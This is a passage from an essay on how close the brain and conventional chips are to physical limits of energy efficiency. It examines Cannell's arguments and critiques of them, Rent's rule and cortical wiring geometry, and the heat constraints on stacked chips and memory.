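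2. **Wires.** Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiny devices, each about a nanometre long, that copy a bit from one to the next and lose the bit's energy each time. This gives about 100 fJ per bit per millimetre for reliable signals and about 10 for unreliable ones. Applied to all the brain's axons and dendrites, at an average of 10 bits per second, the rule gives a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt.
3. **Synapses.** A synapse multiplies an incoming signal by its weight, and it does this with a graded current rather than with digits. A current made of N charged particles fluctuates randomly by about the square root of N. To distinguish 256 levels, which is 8-bit precision, it needs about 256 squared, or 65,000 particles. Cannell rounds this to 100,000. At just under 0.1 eV each, one multiplication takes thousands of electronvolts, and all the brain's synapses together need another 0.1 to 1 watt.

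The two minimums total between 0.2 and 2 watts, and Cannell takes the brain's actual power to be about 10 watts. As a check, he compares the brain with GPUs, which he estimates use about 30 times as much power for similar throughput. He estimates that GPUs are one to two orders of magnitude from their own practical limits.

Cannell was arguing against Yudkowsky. According to Cannell, Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the limits of thermodynamic efficiency. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware could keep improving long after machines match people.

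The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil answered Cannell in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel then offered a prize for careful checks of Cannell's technical claims. The post announcing it, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, brought Yudkowsky and others into the discussion.

### Whether reliable bits have to lose their energy

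DaemonicSigil objects that a machine can recover most of the energy stored in a bit when it erases the bit, and has to release only kT ln 2 as heat, however reliable the bit was. Michael Frank, one of the sources Cannell cites for the higher figure, makes the same point.

The objection is correct as physics, but neurons and ordinary chips don't recover this energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) analyze CMOS, the standard silicon chip technology, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They estimate that storing a bit reliably takes one to two orders of magnitude more energy than the Landauer limit, or about 0.25 to 2.5 eV, and that an ordinary transistor loses most of it as heat each time it switches. Cannell's first step therefore holds only for machines that don't recover the energy, not for all possible machines.

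### Whether wires have a minimum cost

According to DaemonicSigil, thermodynamics sets no minimum on the energy needed to move a bit. A hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy, and the energy used to set it moving can be recovered when it is stopped. Landauer himself argued that communication requires no minimum energy in principle.

In *Thermodynamic efficiency of communication channels*, Freitas, Harunari and Esposito (2026) accept Landauer's argument but derive a minimum energy per bit for a large class of practical channels. In these channels, the sender switches the input suddenly and then holds it until the receiver has settled, as happens at the output of a logic gate. After each switch, the receiver's state no longer matches the input, and the receiver produces entropy as it relaxes into one that does. On average, this entropy is at least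 as large as the information that gets through, so transmitting each bit dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy.

The hard drive is thus a poor guide to ordinary circuits, where moving a bit takes at least as much energy as erasing one. But the result doesn't justify Cannell's rule, which assigns 5 to 50 times kT ln 2 to every nanometre. The minimum of kT ln 2 applies to each use of a channel, whatever its length. A long wire with many amplifiers along it is a chain of channels and must use at least this minimum at each amplifier, but nothing in the physics requires an amplifier every nanometre.

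Cannell supports his rule by pointing out that it predicts the energy that real chip wires use, but the standard capacitor formula, which Merkle used for axons, predicts it too. Ho and colleagues put a chip wire's capacitance at about 2 × 10^-13 farads per millimetre, which gives 100 fJ per millimetre at one volt, matching Cannell's figure. The rule and the formula give different results at lower voltages. At a tenth of a volt, Cannell's rule gives 10 fJ per millimetre and the capacitor formula gives 1 fJ. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes rejects the claim that the losses in chip wires are nearly as low as they will ever get.

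Longer cables use too little energy for Cannell's rule to be a law about wires in general. A 10-gigabit network link uses up to 5 watts to send data 100 metres, including the powered electronics at both ends. That is 5 fJ per bit per millimetre, half of Cannell's lowest figure. One calculation of the heat lost in a cable alone gave 0.05 fJ, 200 times below his figure, though that is the best that one cable could do and real links do worse.

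Merkle estimates that an impulse uses about 5 fJ to jump one millimetre along a myelinated axon. The cell has to spend somewhat more than that to pump the ions back, so the axon's energy use roughly matches Cannell's supposed minimum. The cables suggest that this minimum is too high, though Cannell could take the match as proof that axons are nearly as efficient as physics allows.

Cannell later regretted calling the limit "fundamental" and restricted it to electronics packed as densely as possible. This restriction is a reasonable defence of the limit for chips, because a network cable is far too thick to connect neighbouring transistors. It is less convincing for the brain, whose wires carry ions through salt water and are hundreds of times wider than the nanometre devices in his model.

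### Whether a synapse needs so many molecules

In the prize discussion, Yudkowsky could not see how synapses could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the best possible efficiency, because sending a signal across one involves so many irreversible movements. For each spike, about 10,000 transmitter molecules cross the gap, thousands of ions then flow through the receiving membrane, and the cell has to pump all of them back.

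Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on a single bit, because it also stores a weight, multiplies the incoming signal by it and updates it as the brain learns. He argued that doing this precisely with a graded current takes many particles. Yudkowsky answered that none of this explained why a synapse needed ten thousand molecules. Cannell's square-root argument explains why an analog device would need that many, but it doesn't show that the synapse's task requires an analog device or as much precision as he assumes.

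Each additional bit of precision multiplies the number of particles by four. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because artificial networks seem to need about that much to learn well. The direct measurements he cites suggest about 5 bits, which would reduce the minimum 64-fold. He acknowledges that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits but expects the few precise ones to dominate the average. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (Karbowski, 2012) cites evidence that a typical excitatory synapse has a limited number of distinct states, which also favours a lower figure.

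We can also check Cannell's conclusion against Karbowski's measurements. Dividing the energy use of the primate cortex by its number of synapses, Karbowski got 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second. At Cannell's average of one event every two seconds, each event uses 210,000 to 370,000 eV. DaemonicSigil puts Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit multiplication at about 6,000 eV, so the cortex uses 35 to 60 times as much. Part of that energy goes to wiring and upkeep, but the gap is still closer to two orders of magnitude than to one, even if we accept all of Cannell's assumptions about precision.

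DaemonicSigil makes the comparison with digital arithmetic. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and discarding them erases at most 16 bits, which requires a minimum of only 0.32 eV, almost 20,000 times less than the analog figure. But this counts only the inputs, so it assumes a circuit that recovers the energy of every intermediate step. An efficient conventional circuit erases about 500 bits during an 8-bit multiplication. That takes about 9 eV at the Landauer limit, or 500 eV, excluding wires, at Cannell's 1 eV per reliable bit. Even 500 eV is less than the analog figure, but only by a factor of about 12, and the digital circuit takes up more room than a synapse and doesn't store the weight.

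DaemonicSigil's general complaint was that Cannell had presented engineering difficulties as thermodynamic limits. Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which include the brain and the machines people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. With that restriction, his disagreement with Yudkowsky over the number largely disappears. Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude is about right as the brain's distance from the Landauer limit, if Carlsmith's central estimate is correct, and Cannell's one or two orders is defensible as its distance from the best conventional machine. Cannell's figure is the relevant one for future machines unless and until someone can build computers that recover their signal energy.

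### How much further conventional chips can improve

Ho and colleagues provide a way to test the restricted claim without relying on Cannell's model. They estimated the highest energy efficiency that CMOS chips could ever reach, using 4-bit arithmetic to get an optimistic figure. In their model, the energy of one operation has two parts:

energy per FLOP = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires charged × length × capacitance per length × voltage²).

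They then set a plausible range for each quantity in the best possible chip:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor switches, or wires charged, per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Energy per switch, joules | 3 × 10^-20 | 10^-18 |
| Average wire length, nanometres | 12.5 | 190 |
| Wire capacitance, farads per metre | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| Voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

With every quantity at the geometric midpoint of its range, the switches and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules. To allow for the uncertainty, Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values from the ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

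At Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, and the best possible conventional chip would be about 90 times as efficient. If the brain's operations are equivalent to 8-bit operations, the chip's advantage shrinks to about 24 times, because the energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the precision. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, it is about as efficient as the chip. Cannell's claim is plausible by this test, but like every other assessment of the brain's efficiency, it depends on an uncertain estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second.

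By this estimate, chips could still become much more efficient. NVIDIA's H100, which was current when Ho and colleagues wrote, performs 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. They estimate that the limit at that precision is 2.9 × 10^14, about 207 times higher. Rubin, two generations after the H100, performs between 1.7 and 2.2 × 10^12 according to its published 16-bit peak and power settings, so the limit is still 130 to 170 times higher. Most of Rubin's advertised gain over the H100 comes from lower precision and from larger chips that draw more power.

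Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, also gives about two orders of magnitude for conventional chips. It takes that number from Epoch, where Ho and Erdil worked on their estimate, so it is not independent support. It puts the Landauer limit about six and a half orders away, starting from 10^13 FLOP per joule today and allowing ten erased bits per FLOP. Ten bits is generous for the same reason as DaemonicSigil's 0.32 eV. With 500 erased bits per FLOP, the distance falls to a little under five orders.

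Chipmakers may not reach even the conventional ceiling soon. Much of the improvement would come from smaller transistors with shorter wires, but the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite has the spacing of transistor gates shrinking only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* notes that the projected date for a half-pitch of 8 nanometres (half the distance between repeated features on a chip) has slipped from 2028 to 2033. The ceiling does not cover designs that break its assumptions, including analog circuits, chips that compute inside their memory, carbon nanotubes and circuits that recover their signal energy.

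Electricity is so far a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. In the prize discussion, Byrnes argued that a machine as capable as a person could use a thousand times the brain's power and its electricity would still cost less per hour than the minimum wage. Such a machine would use 20 kilowatts, which would cost $2 per hour at the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that Ho and colleagues assume. Cannell replied that the total supply of power would then be the limit. By his figures, all the power the world produces, less than 5 terawatts, would run at most 250 million such machines, about one for every 30 people alive.

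## What three-dimensional wiring gives the brain

Kurzweil credits the brain's powers to both its parallelism and its use of the third dimension. Parallelism comes from the number of connections that work at the same time. The third dimension affects how much room those connections take up and how far signals travel, and we can use simple geometry to work out how much it helps.

### Wires across the middle

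Suppose each of N elements sends one wire to another element chosen at random. If we cut the machine in half, each wire has an even chance of connecting the two halves, so about N/2 wires cross the cut. That is N wires to within a factor of two, and the cut has to be large enough for all of them to pass through.

- On a surface, the cut is a line, and the wires cross it side by side. The line must be about N wire widths long, so the machine's side grows as N and its area as N^2.
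- In a volume, the cut is a plane, and the wires can cross it in rows stacked on top of one another. The plane needs an area of about N wire cross-sections, so the side grows as N^(1/2) and the volume as N^(3/2).

With 10^10 neurons and wires one micrometre wide, the flat machine would be 10 kilometres on a side. The solid one would be a 10-centimetre cube with a volume of one litre, close to the brain's 1.3 litres. At 10 metres per second, a typical speed for a nerve signal, crossing the cube would take 10 milliseconds and crossing the flat machine almost 17 minutes.

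Real chips have some thickness. Kurzweil noted that one layer of circuitry took up to 20 layers of material, and if all 20 carried wires, the side would shrink from 10 kilometres to 500 metres. Real neurons also have thousands of connections instead of one, and with 1,000 separate random wires per neuron, even the solid machine would be more than three metres on a side. The brain avoids this size partly because a single axon branches to serve thousands of synapses, and partly because many of the brain's connections are short.

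### Local connections and Rent's rule

Engineers describe how local a network's connections are with Rent's rule, named after an IBM employee who noticed the pattern in the 1960s. In the form given in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, a review, the rule is

C = k × N^p,

where C is the number of connections between a block of N elements and everything outside it, k is the average number of connections per element, and p is the Rent exponent. When p is 1, the number of outside connections grows in proportion to the block, as it does for small blocks of a large random network. When p is lower, larger blocks keep a larger share of their connections inside. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, a study of the fruit fly's wiring, points out that the rule is an observation with some scatter and has no underlying theory. It nevertheless holds roughly for almost every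 computing system in which anyone has measured it.

The exponent p determines whether wires force a machine to spread out. If elements sit at a fixed density on a surface, the edge of a block of N elements grows as N^(1/2). The wires fit when p is below 1/2, but above 1/2 the number of wires that must cross the edge eventually outgrows it, which pushes the elements apart. In a volume, the block's outer surface grows as N^(2/3), so this happens only when p is above 2/3.

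Once the wires determine the size, the side length grows as N^p on a surface and as N^(p/2) in a volume. The table gives the results for 10^10 elements, with k = 1 and elements and wires both one micrometre wide.

| Wiring | Side of flat machine | Side of solid machine |
|---|---|---|
| So local that wires need no extra room | 10 cm | 2.2 mm |
| Rent exponent of 0.75 | 32 m | 5.6 mm |
| Random (exponent of 1) | 10 km | 10 cm |

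Neurons take up far more room than this, so the ratios matter more than the sizes. At an exponent of 0.75, wiring multiplies the flat machine's area by 100,000 but the solid machine's volume by only 18.

### Rent exponents in brains and chips

Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, estimated the exponent for a small chip circuit, the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and the human brain. They divided each network into halves, quarters and so on, cutting as few connections as possible, and counted the connections that crossed each division. They then rewired each network at random and repeated the measurement.

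| Network | Elements | Rent exponent | After random rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip circuit | 440 logic gates | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |
| Roundworm | 277 neurons | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.05 |
| Human brain, from regional volumes | 104 regions | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.82 ± 0.06 |
| Human brain, from fibre tracing | 1,000 regions | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |

The fibre tracing used brain scans of five people. The other human network came from 259 people and is less direct, because it treats two regions as connected if their volumes tend to vary together from person to person.

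All three nervous-system estimates are above 2/3, so these networks need some extra room for wires even in three dimensions, and far more on a surface. The measurements are imprecise, though. A very large random network should have an exponent close to 1, but the small random networks here came out at 0.79 to 0.86, so the method can barely distinguish the worm's wiring from random wiring. The human figures also describe connections between whole regions, each containing millions of neurons. The review *The fractal brain* concludes that Rent's rule applies to the worm and to the modules of the fly's brain, but that nobody has settled whether it applies to the mammalian neocortex.

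Connection lengths give a clearer result. In the fibre-tracing network, the average connection was 4.6 times as long as the typical spacing between regions. Random rewiring raised this to 10.9, and rewiring to minimise connection length reduced it to 2.2. The brain's long-range connections are therefore less than half as long as they would be if wired at random, but about twice as long as they have to be.

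The shortest wiring also had a lower Rent exponent, 0.57. Bassett and colleagues infer that brains evolved to use more wire than the minimum in return for a more richly connected network. They point out that high-performance processors have higher exponents than memory chips, which makes their explanation plausible but doesn't show what the brain gains from its extra connections.

### The share of the cortex that is wire

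Even within the cortex, wires take up most of the space. In *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits*, Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002) cite figures of about 100,000 neurons, a billion synapses and four kilometres of axon per cubic millimetre. They counted both axons and dendrites as wire and asked what share of the tissue it should occupy.

The answer depends on the speed of the signals. In axons without insulating myelin, speed grows as the square root of diameter. Thickening every axon makes signals faster but also pushes the synapses apart, so the signals have farther to go. The best compromise follows in three steps:

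1. Let f be the fraction of the tissue that is wire. The other components keep a fixed volume, so the total volume is proportional to 1/(1 − f), and the side x is proportional to (1 − f)^(−1/3).
2. The wires lengthen in proportion to x. Their total volume, f × x^3, is therefore proportional to x × d^2, where d is their diameter, so d is proportional to x × f^(1/2).
3. The delay is distance divided by speed, or x/d^(1/2). Substituting for x and d makes it proportional to f^(−1/4) × (1 − f)^(−1/6).

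This expression is smallest when f is 3/5. Chklovskii and Stevens had earlier found, in *Wiring Optimization in the Brain* (1999), that the number of synapses per neuron is highest when wire takes up about 60% of the cortex.

Chklovskii and colleagues tested the prediction by measuring electron microscope images from three regions of mouse cortex. Wire took up 59%, 62% and 54% of the volume, averaging 58.5%. The samples contained no cell bodies or blood vessels. Including them would put the share between 50% and 66%, depending on whether they count as wire.

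The agreement is good, but the prediction is not very demanding. By the formula above, any wire fraction between 40% and 80% gives a delay within 5% of the minimum, so natural selection for speed alone would have done little to keep the cortex close to 60%. Chklovskii and colleagues also allow that evolution may have optimized something else that happens to produce the same fraction.

Their model does show how tightly space constrains the cortex. At the optimum, adding synapses lengthens delays, weakens signals in the dendrites or causes some other loss. If the brain stores memories by growing new synapses, it must therefore remove others to keep performing as well.

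### White matter in larger brains

The grey matter of the cortex consists of cell bodies and local wiring. The white matter beneath it contains the long axons, many of them coated in myelin. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, reported that mammals with larger brains have more white matter relative to grey matter.

Their model predicts that the volume of white matter grows as the 4/3 power of the volume of grey matter. The same exponent follows if every cubic millimetre of grey matter sends out the same total cross-section of long fibres, whatever the size of the brain. The fibres' length grows with the width of the brain, roughly as the cube root of its volume, so white matter grows as the volume of grey matter times its cube root. A brain with ten times as much grey matter would have about 22 times as much white matter.

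Measured exponents are a little lower. *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex* (Bush and Allman, 2003) gives 1.28 for the neocortex and 1.13 for the cerebellum in 45 mammal species. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* gives 1.18 for monkeys, apes and humans.

Bassett and colleagues connect these exponents to Rent's rule. The number of axons that can pass through a cross-section of white matter grows as the 2/3 power of the white matter's volume. If that number also grows as the grey matter's volume to the power p, then white matter grows as grey matter to the power 3p/2. An exponent of 1.28 implies a p of about 0.85, while random wiring would give an exponent of 1.5. Bassett and colleagues measured p in the human networks by drawing boxes in physical space and got values from 0.78 to 0.83, which predict exponents of 1.17 to 1.24.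 These are encouragingly close to 1.28, but the calculation assumes that a square millimetre of white matter holds the same number of axons in every species.

Later work casts doubt on a single law for all mammals. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* compared several groups and found no universal relation between white and gray matter volume. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* found that rodents and primates differ greatly. Its exponents imply that a tenfold increase in cortical neurons makes a rodent's cortex about 45 times as large but a primate's only about 9 times as large. Wiring can't explain the whole increase in rodents, since even random wiring would require only a 32-fold increase. Larger cells are a likely cause. Primates seem to add neurons with little or no increase in the space per neuron, so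 a brain can grow considerably before wiring crowds out everything else.

### Axon thickness, speed and the size of brains

Thickening an axon speeds up its signals more if the axon has myelin, because speed then grows in direct proportion to diameter instead of to its square root. Even so, the speed of signals in long axons limits what a larger brain can do.

If a brain doubled in length, width and height, signals would have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time, so myelinated axons would have to be twice as thick. A cut through the middle would have four times the area, but each axon would also take up four times as much of it. The brain would have eight times the volume but room for no more long axons than before. Unmyelinated axons would need four times the diameter, and so sixteen times the cross-section, to double their speed, so only a quarter as many would fit. A larger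 brain must therefore have longer delays, have fewer long connections per neuron, or limit thick axons to a few urgent signals.

Mammals appear to do the last of these to some extent. According to *Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling* (2008), as brains get larger, from shrews to whales, white matter shifts from thin, slow axons without myelin to thick, fast ones with myelin. The fastest axons cross the neocortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds.

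Most signals take longer. *Speed Limits in Mammalian Brains* (Wang, 2004), a set of lecture slides from a physics programme, puts the time to cross a brain at 10 to 200 milliseconds. It lists extreme speed as the advantage of at most 5% of axons, and saving space or energy as the advantage of the rest. A signal crosses a synapse in about a millisecond, but the voltage change it causes in the receiving neuron lasts 10 to 100 milliseconds. On many routes, faster axons would gain little because the receiving neuron's response takes about as long as the signal's trip.

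This balance could carry over to a much faster machine. Electrical signals can travel at up to 10^8 metres per second, ten million times as fast as a signal in a 10-metre-per-second axon. Kurzweil's circuits are faster than synapses by the same factor, so the wires in a brain-sized machine running ten million times as fast as the brain could in principle keep up. The wires in the 32-metre flat machine in the earlier table could not, because a signal would need at least 320 nanoseconds to cross the machine, and a circuit running at two billion steps per second would complete 640 steps in that time.

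### How much the brain owes to the third dimension

The cortex uses depth less than Kurzweil's description suggests. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, a comparison of 14 primate species, reports an average surface area of 1,555 square centimetres for the human cortex. Spread flat, the cortex would be a square 39 centimetres on a side and about 3 millimetres thick. With 2 × 10^10 neurons, it is only about a hundred neurons deep.

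We estimate that this depth and the folding together shorten distances about 40-fold, not counting any room for long wires. If the same neurons lay in a single layer at their present spacing, they would form a square about 4 metres on a side. Stacking them a hundred deep reduces the side to 39 centimetres. Folding the sheet then fits it into a cerebrum of 905 cubic centimetres, the volume of a cube slightly under 10 centimetres on a side.

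The third dimension helps the long wires much more. The usual textbook figure is that about 200 million axons connect the two halves of the brain. If each is one micrometre wide, they fit in a bundle with a cross-section of two square centimetres. Laid side by side in a single layer, they would form a strip 200 metres wide.

In larger primate brains, the cortex mostly grows in area instead of thickness. The galago, a small primate, has a cerebrum of 2.6 cubic centimetres and 11 square centimetres of cortex. Enlarging it to human size without changing its shape would give about 540 square centimetres of cortex, roughly a third of what people have. The cortex takes up about half of the human cerebrum, and much of the rest is white matter. A chip has a broadly similar layout, with a thin layer of active elements and a stack of wires, but the brain's wiring is far deeper.

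Kurzweil's calculation, which multiplies neurons by connections by rate, also does not include depth. A flat brain with the same synapses firing at the same rate would have the same throughput, but its regions would take far longer to exchange signals. The parallelism in Kurzweil's total comes from the 10^14 connections, and the third dimension lets them fit close enough together to be useful. At a billion synapses per cubic millimetre, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses fit into 0.1 to 1 litre. In a single layer, with a square micrometre each, they would cover 100 to 1,000 square metres. A square sheet of the larger size would be about 32 metres wide. A signal travelling at 10 metres per second would take more than three seconds to cross it, and a thought that depended on repeated exchanges between distant regions would slow down accordingly.

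The brain has another advantage that Kurzweil mentions but doesn't count. He places both its calculations and its knowledge in the connections, so each synapse stores a weight where the brain uses it. A conventional computer has to fetch the weight from memory. At one byte per synaptic event and Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^15 events per second, a machine that fetched every weight would need the memory bandwidth of 0.5 to about 50 Rubin GPUs, which is affordable. At ten million times the brain's speed, it would need the bandwidth of 5 million to 500 million GPUs. Storing weights where they are used therefore matters much more for exceeding the brain's speed than for matching it.

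A flat machine could also store memory in place, so this advantage doesn't depend on the third dimension. A drawback of storing memory in place is that a synapse handling one event every one to ten seconds is idle most of the time, whereas a chip can fetch a weight once and use it on many people's texts.

Kurzweil's inference from the brain to future machines is weaker for the same reason. The brain needs a huge number of connections working at once because each one is slow. A fast circuit can do the work of many connections one after another, so a machine needs fewer elements, and the fewer it has, the less it gains from the third dimension. At a Rent exponent of 0.75, a three-dimensional layout is 5,600 times narrower than a flat one for 10^10 elements but only about 420 times narrower for 10^7, roughly the number of multiplications a Rubin GPU performs in one clock cycle. But circuits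 reused in this way need a constant supply of stored weights, so the third dimension may be most valuable in machines as a way to put memory next to the circuits that use it.

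## Stacked chips, carbon nanotubes and the removal of heat

Kurzweil expected flat chips to give way to three-dimensional circuits. Chipmakers have since stacked memory hundreds of layers high, but they have hardly begun to stack logic, the circuits that compute. Heat is the main reason for the difference, and it also limits how many brains' worth of computing a small volume could hold.

### How chips use the third dimension

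Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, has the most layers. Each cell stores bits as trapped electric charge. Manufacturers deposit a stack of alternating films, etch narrow holes through them and line the holes with storage material. A cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting film, so one round of etching makes cells in a hundred or more layers.

In August 2025 SK hynix announced that it had begun mass-producing a 321-layer flash chip that stores four bits in each cell. The chip holds two terabits and transfers data twice as fast as the company's earlier four-bit chips, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). The tallest commercial flash from its rivals Samsung and Kioxia has 286 and 218 layers respectively, according to TrendForce's *The Race to 400-Layer NAND* (2026). Kioxia's next design has 332 layers and should store 59% more data per unit of area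 than its 218-layer chips. Most of that gain comes from the 52% increase in layers. Reading a gigabyte should take about 75 millijoules instead of 100.

Adding more layers is getting harder. SK hynix plans to mass-produce chips with 375 layers by the end of 2026, after first aiming for about 400. As the stack grows, the conducting films get thinner and their resistance rises, so the company is replacing some of the tungsten in them with molybdenum. TechSpot reports that the design has passed verification and that existing factories will make it.

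A 321-layer flash stack has about three times as many layers as the cortex has neurons through its depth, though the stack is only some 15 micrometres thick. At one byte per synapse, 400 to 4,000 of SK hynix's chips would hold the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Using the chips at the brain's pace would be much harder. Reading one byte for each of Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second would take between 750 watts and 75 kilowatts at Kioxia's 75 millijoules per gigabyte. The actual power would be higher, because flash reads thousands of neighbouring bytes at a time and synaptic events are scattered.

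Processors therefore work from a faster kind of memory, DRAM, which holds each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. For accelerators, manufacturers stack finished DRAM chips and connect them with vertical wires that pass through the silicon, making high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. The stacks sit beside the GPU on a shared slab of fine wiring. First-generation HBM moved 128 gigabytes per second per stack. Rubin has eight stacks of twelve memory chips each and moves 19.2 terabytes per second in total, or 2.4 terabytes per second per stack, about 19 times as much as the first generation. Stacking also saves energy because the data travels over short wires. NVIDIA engineers estimated in 2017 that HBM used about 4 picojoules per bit (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules), compared with about 14 for ordinary graphics memory.

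Manufacturers can also fuse the copper pads of two finished chips without solder. The American chip designer AMD has sold processors with an extra memory chip attached this way since 2022. It claims that such a bond uses less than a third as much energy per signal as a soldered connection. In the first versions, the memory sat on top of the processor and separated it from the cooler. AMD moved the memory underneath in 2024, and the base clock of its best-known model in the series rose from 4.2 to 4.7 GHz, though a newer processor design also helped.

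The most ambitious method is to build new transistors on top of finished ones. It allows far more vertical connections than bonding because it doesn't require aligning two separate chips. However, making a good silicon transistor usually takes temperatures near 1,000 °C, and anything much above 400 °C damages the wiring underneath. Several companies are developing a more modest version that stacks the two transistors of a complementary pair. This would save up to about half the area of a circuit but add only one layer.

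Stacked memory is also easier to manufacture than stacked logic. A flash maker can shape many layers together because they are identical, and can replace faulty cells with spares. Each layer of logic needs its own pattern and production steps. If each layer has a 90% chance of working and the layers can't be tested separately, a stack of ten works only 35% of the time. Better factories could overcome these problems, but they could not change the heat that each layer gives off when it runs.

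### How heat limits a stack

If every cubic centimetre of a cube produces q watts and each side is L centimetres long, the cube produces q × L^3 watts in total. Its surface area is 6 × L^2 square centimetres, so each square centimetre of surface has to pass q × L/6 watts. A cube twice as wide must lose twice as much heat through every square centimetre.

A stack of chips usually has only one cooled face. If it has n layers, each producing p watts per square centimetre, then n × p watts must leave through each square centimetre of that face. The lower layers must also be warmer than the upper ones, or heat would not flow upwards. The temperature difference follows in three steps:

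1. All the heat produced below a given level flows up through it, so the flow rises steadily from zero at the bottom to n × p at the top. Its average is n × p/2.
2. The temperature falls with height at a rate equal to the flow divided by the material's thermal conductivity, k.
3. If each layer has thickness t, the whole stack has thickness n × t, and the bottom is warmer than the top by n^2 × p × t/(2k).

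At 4 picojoules per bit, Rubin's memory traffic would use about 600 of its 1,800 to 2,300 watts. The remaining power, spread over the roughly 17 square centimetres of its two compute dies, comes to about 70 to 100 watts per square centimetre. If engineers thinned such dies to 50 micrometres and stacked them, the temperature difference between the bottom and top of the stack would be 25 °C for ten layers and 2,500 °C for a hundred. This assumes that each layer produces 100 watts per square centimetre and that the stack has a thermal conductivity of 1 watt per centimetre per degree, a little below that of pure silicon.

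For ten layers, the cooler is a bigger problem than the temperature difference inside the stack, because it would have to remove 1,000 watts per square centimetre. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford removed 790 watts per square centimetre from a small chip, which warmed by about 71 °C, by pumping water through microscopic channels in the silicon. Later coolers have done somewhat better. Channels between the layers would help more, but they take up room and lengthen the vertical wires.

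Memory produces much less heat than logic because only a few of its cells are active at any moment. By the same estimate, each of Rubin's memory stacks gives off about 75 watts. A stack has twelve memory chips and a control chip beneath them, so each layer gives off around 5 watts per square centimetre, about a twentieth of the figure for logic.

The attraction of stacking memory on top of a GPU is bandwidth, because a chip can have many more connections across its face than along its edges. Cannell points out in *Brain Efficiency* that shrinking a flat chip's features by a factor of D fits D^2 times as many transistors into the same area but only D times as many wires along the edge. The number of connections across the face would grow as fast as the number of transistors.

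imec (2025), a Belgian research centre for chip technology, simulated this arrangement and presented the results in December 2025. In the model, which Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) describes, four stacks of twelve memory chips sit directly on a GPU, with the cooler on top of the memory. The GPU's heat has to pass through all of it. During a realistic AI training job, the GPU reached 141.7 °C. With the memory beside the GPU and the same cooling, the peak was 69.1 °C.

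imec then tried several remedies together. It removed the control chip from the bottom of each memory stack, merged neighbouring stacks, improved the paths that carry heat through the silicon and cooled the package from both sides. It also halved the GPU's clock rate, which on its own lowered the peak from 120 °C to below 100 °C. With all the remedies, the GPU peaked at 70.8 °C, almost the same as in the side-by-side design. That is comfortable for DRAM, which has to refresh its contents more often above about 85 °C and so loses speed and power.

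Halving the clock rate slowed training steps by only 28%, presumably because the GPU spends much of each step waiting for data. imec says the stacked package, though slower, still does more work per unit of area than the conventional one, since memory no longer takes up space beside the GPU. The result comes from a simulation, and imec sells research partnerships in this field, but its figures without the remedies strongly suggest that overheating would be a serious problem in stacking logic on logic.

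### Whether a smaller brain would overheat

Cannell used heat to explain the size of the brain. He estimated the smallest volume that its synapses and wires could occupy and concluded that the brain's radius is at most about 100 times larger than necessary, and more likely 10 times. He then calculated how hot a smaller brain would get.

Cannell's calculation uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law, by which a black body radiates 5.67 × 10^-8 × T^4 watts per square metre at a temperature of T kelvin. He divided 10 watts by a surface of 0.01 square metres to get 1,000 watts per square metre, about the strength of sunlight at the ground. A body that could lose this heat only by radiation would settle at more than 90 °C. If its radius shrank by a factor of 10 and its power stayed the same, each square metre would have to radiate 100 times as much. Its temperature would rise by a factor of 3.16, the fourth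 root of 100, to about 1,180 kelvin. Shrinking the radius by a factor of 100 would raise it to about 3,750 kelvin. Cannell concluded that the brain is larger than its components require partly because it needs cooling.

The starting figure is too high, because a sphere of 1.3 litres has a surface area of 0.058 square metres, almost six times what he assumed. With that area, radiating 10 watts requires a temperature of only 235 kelvin, or −38 °C. But a brain with a tenth of the radius would still be too hot, at about 740 kelvin.

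In the debate that followed, one critic objected that radiation is the wrong law. Blood carries heat away from the brain, and a metal heat sink carries it away from a chip, so the relevant law is conduction, in which the flow of heat is proportional to the temperature gradient. The critic also pointed out that, in Cannell's own model, the energy used by wires falls in proportion to their length. If a brain that spends its energy on wires becomes half as wide, then:

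1. Its power halves, and its surface falls to a quarter.
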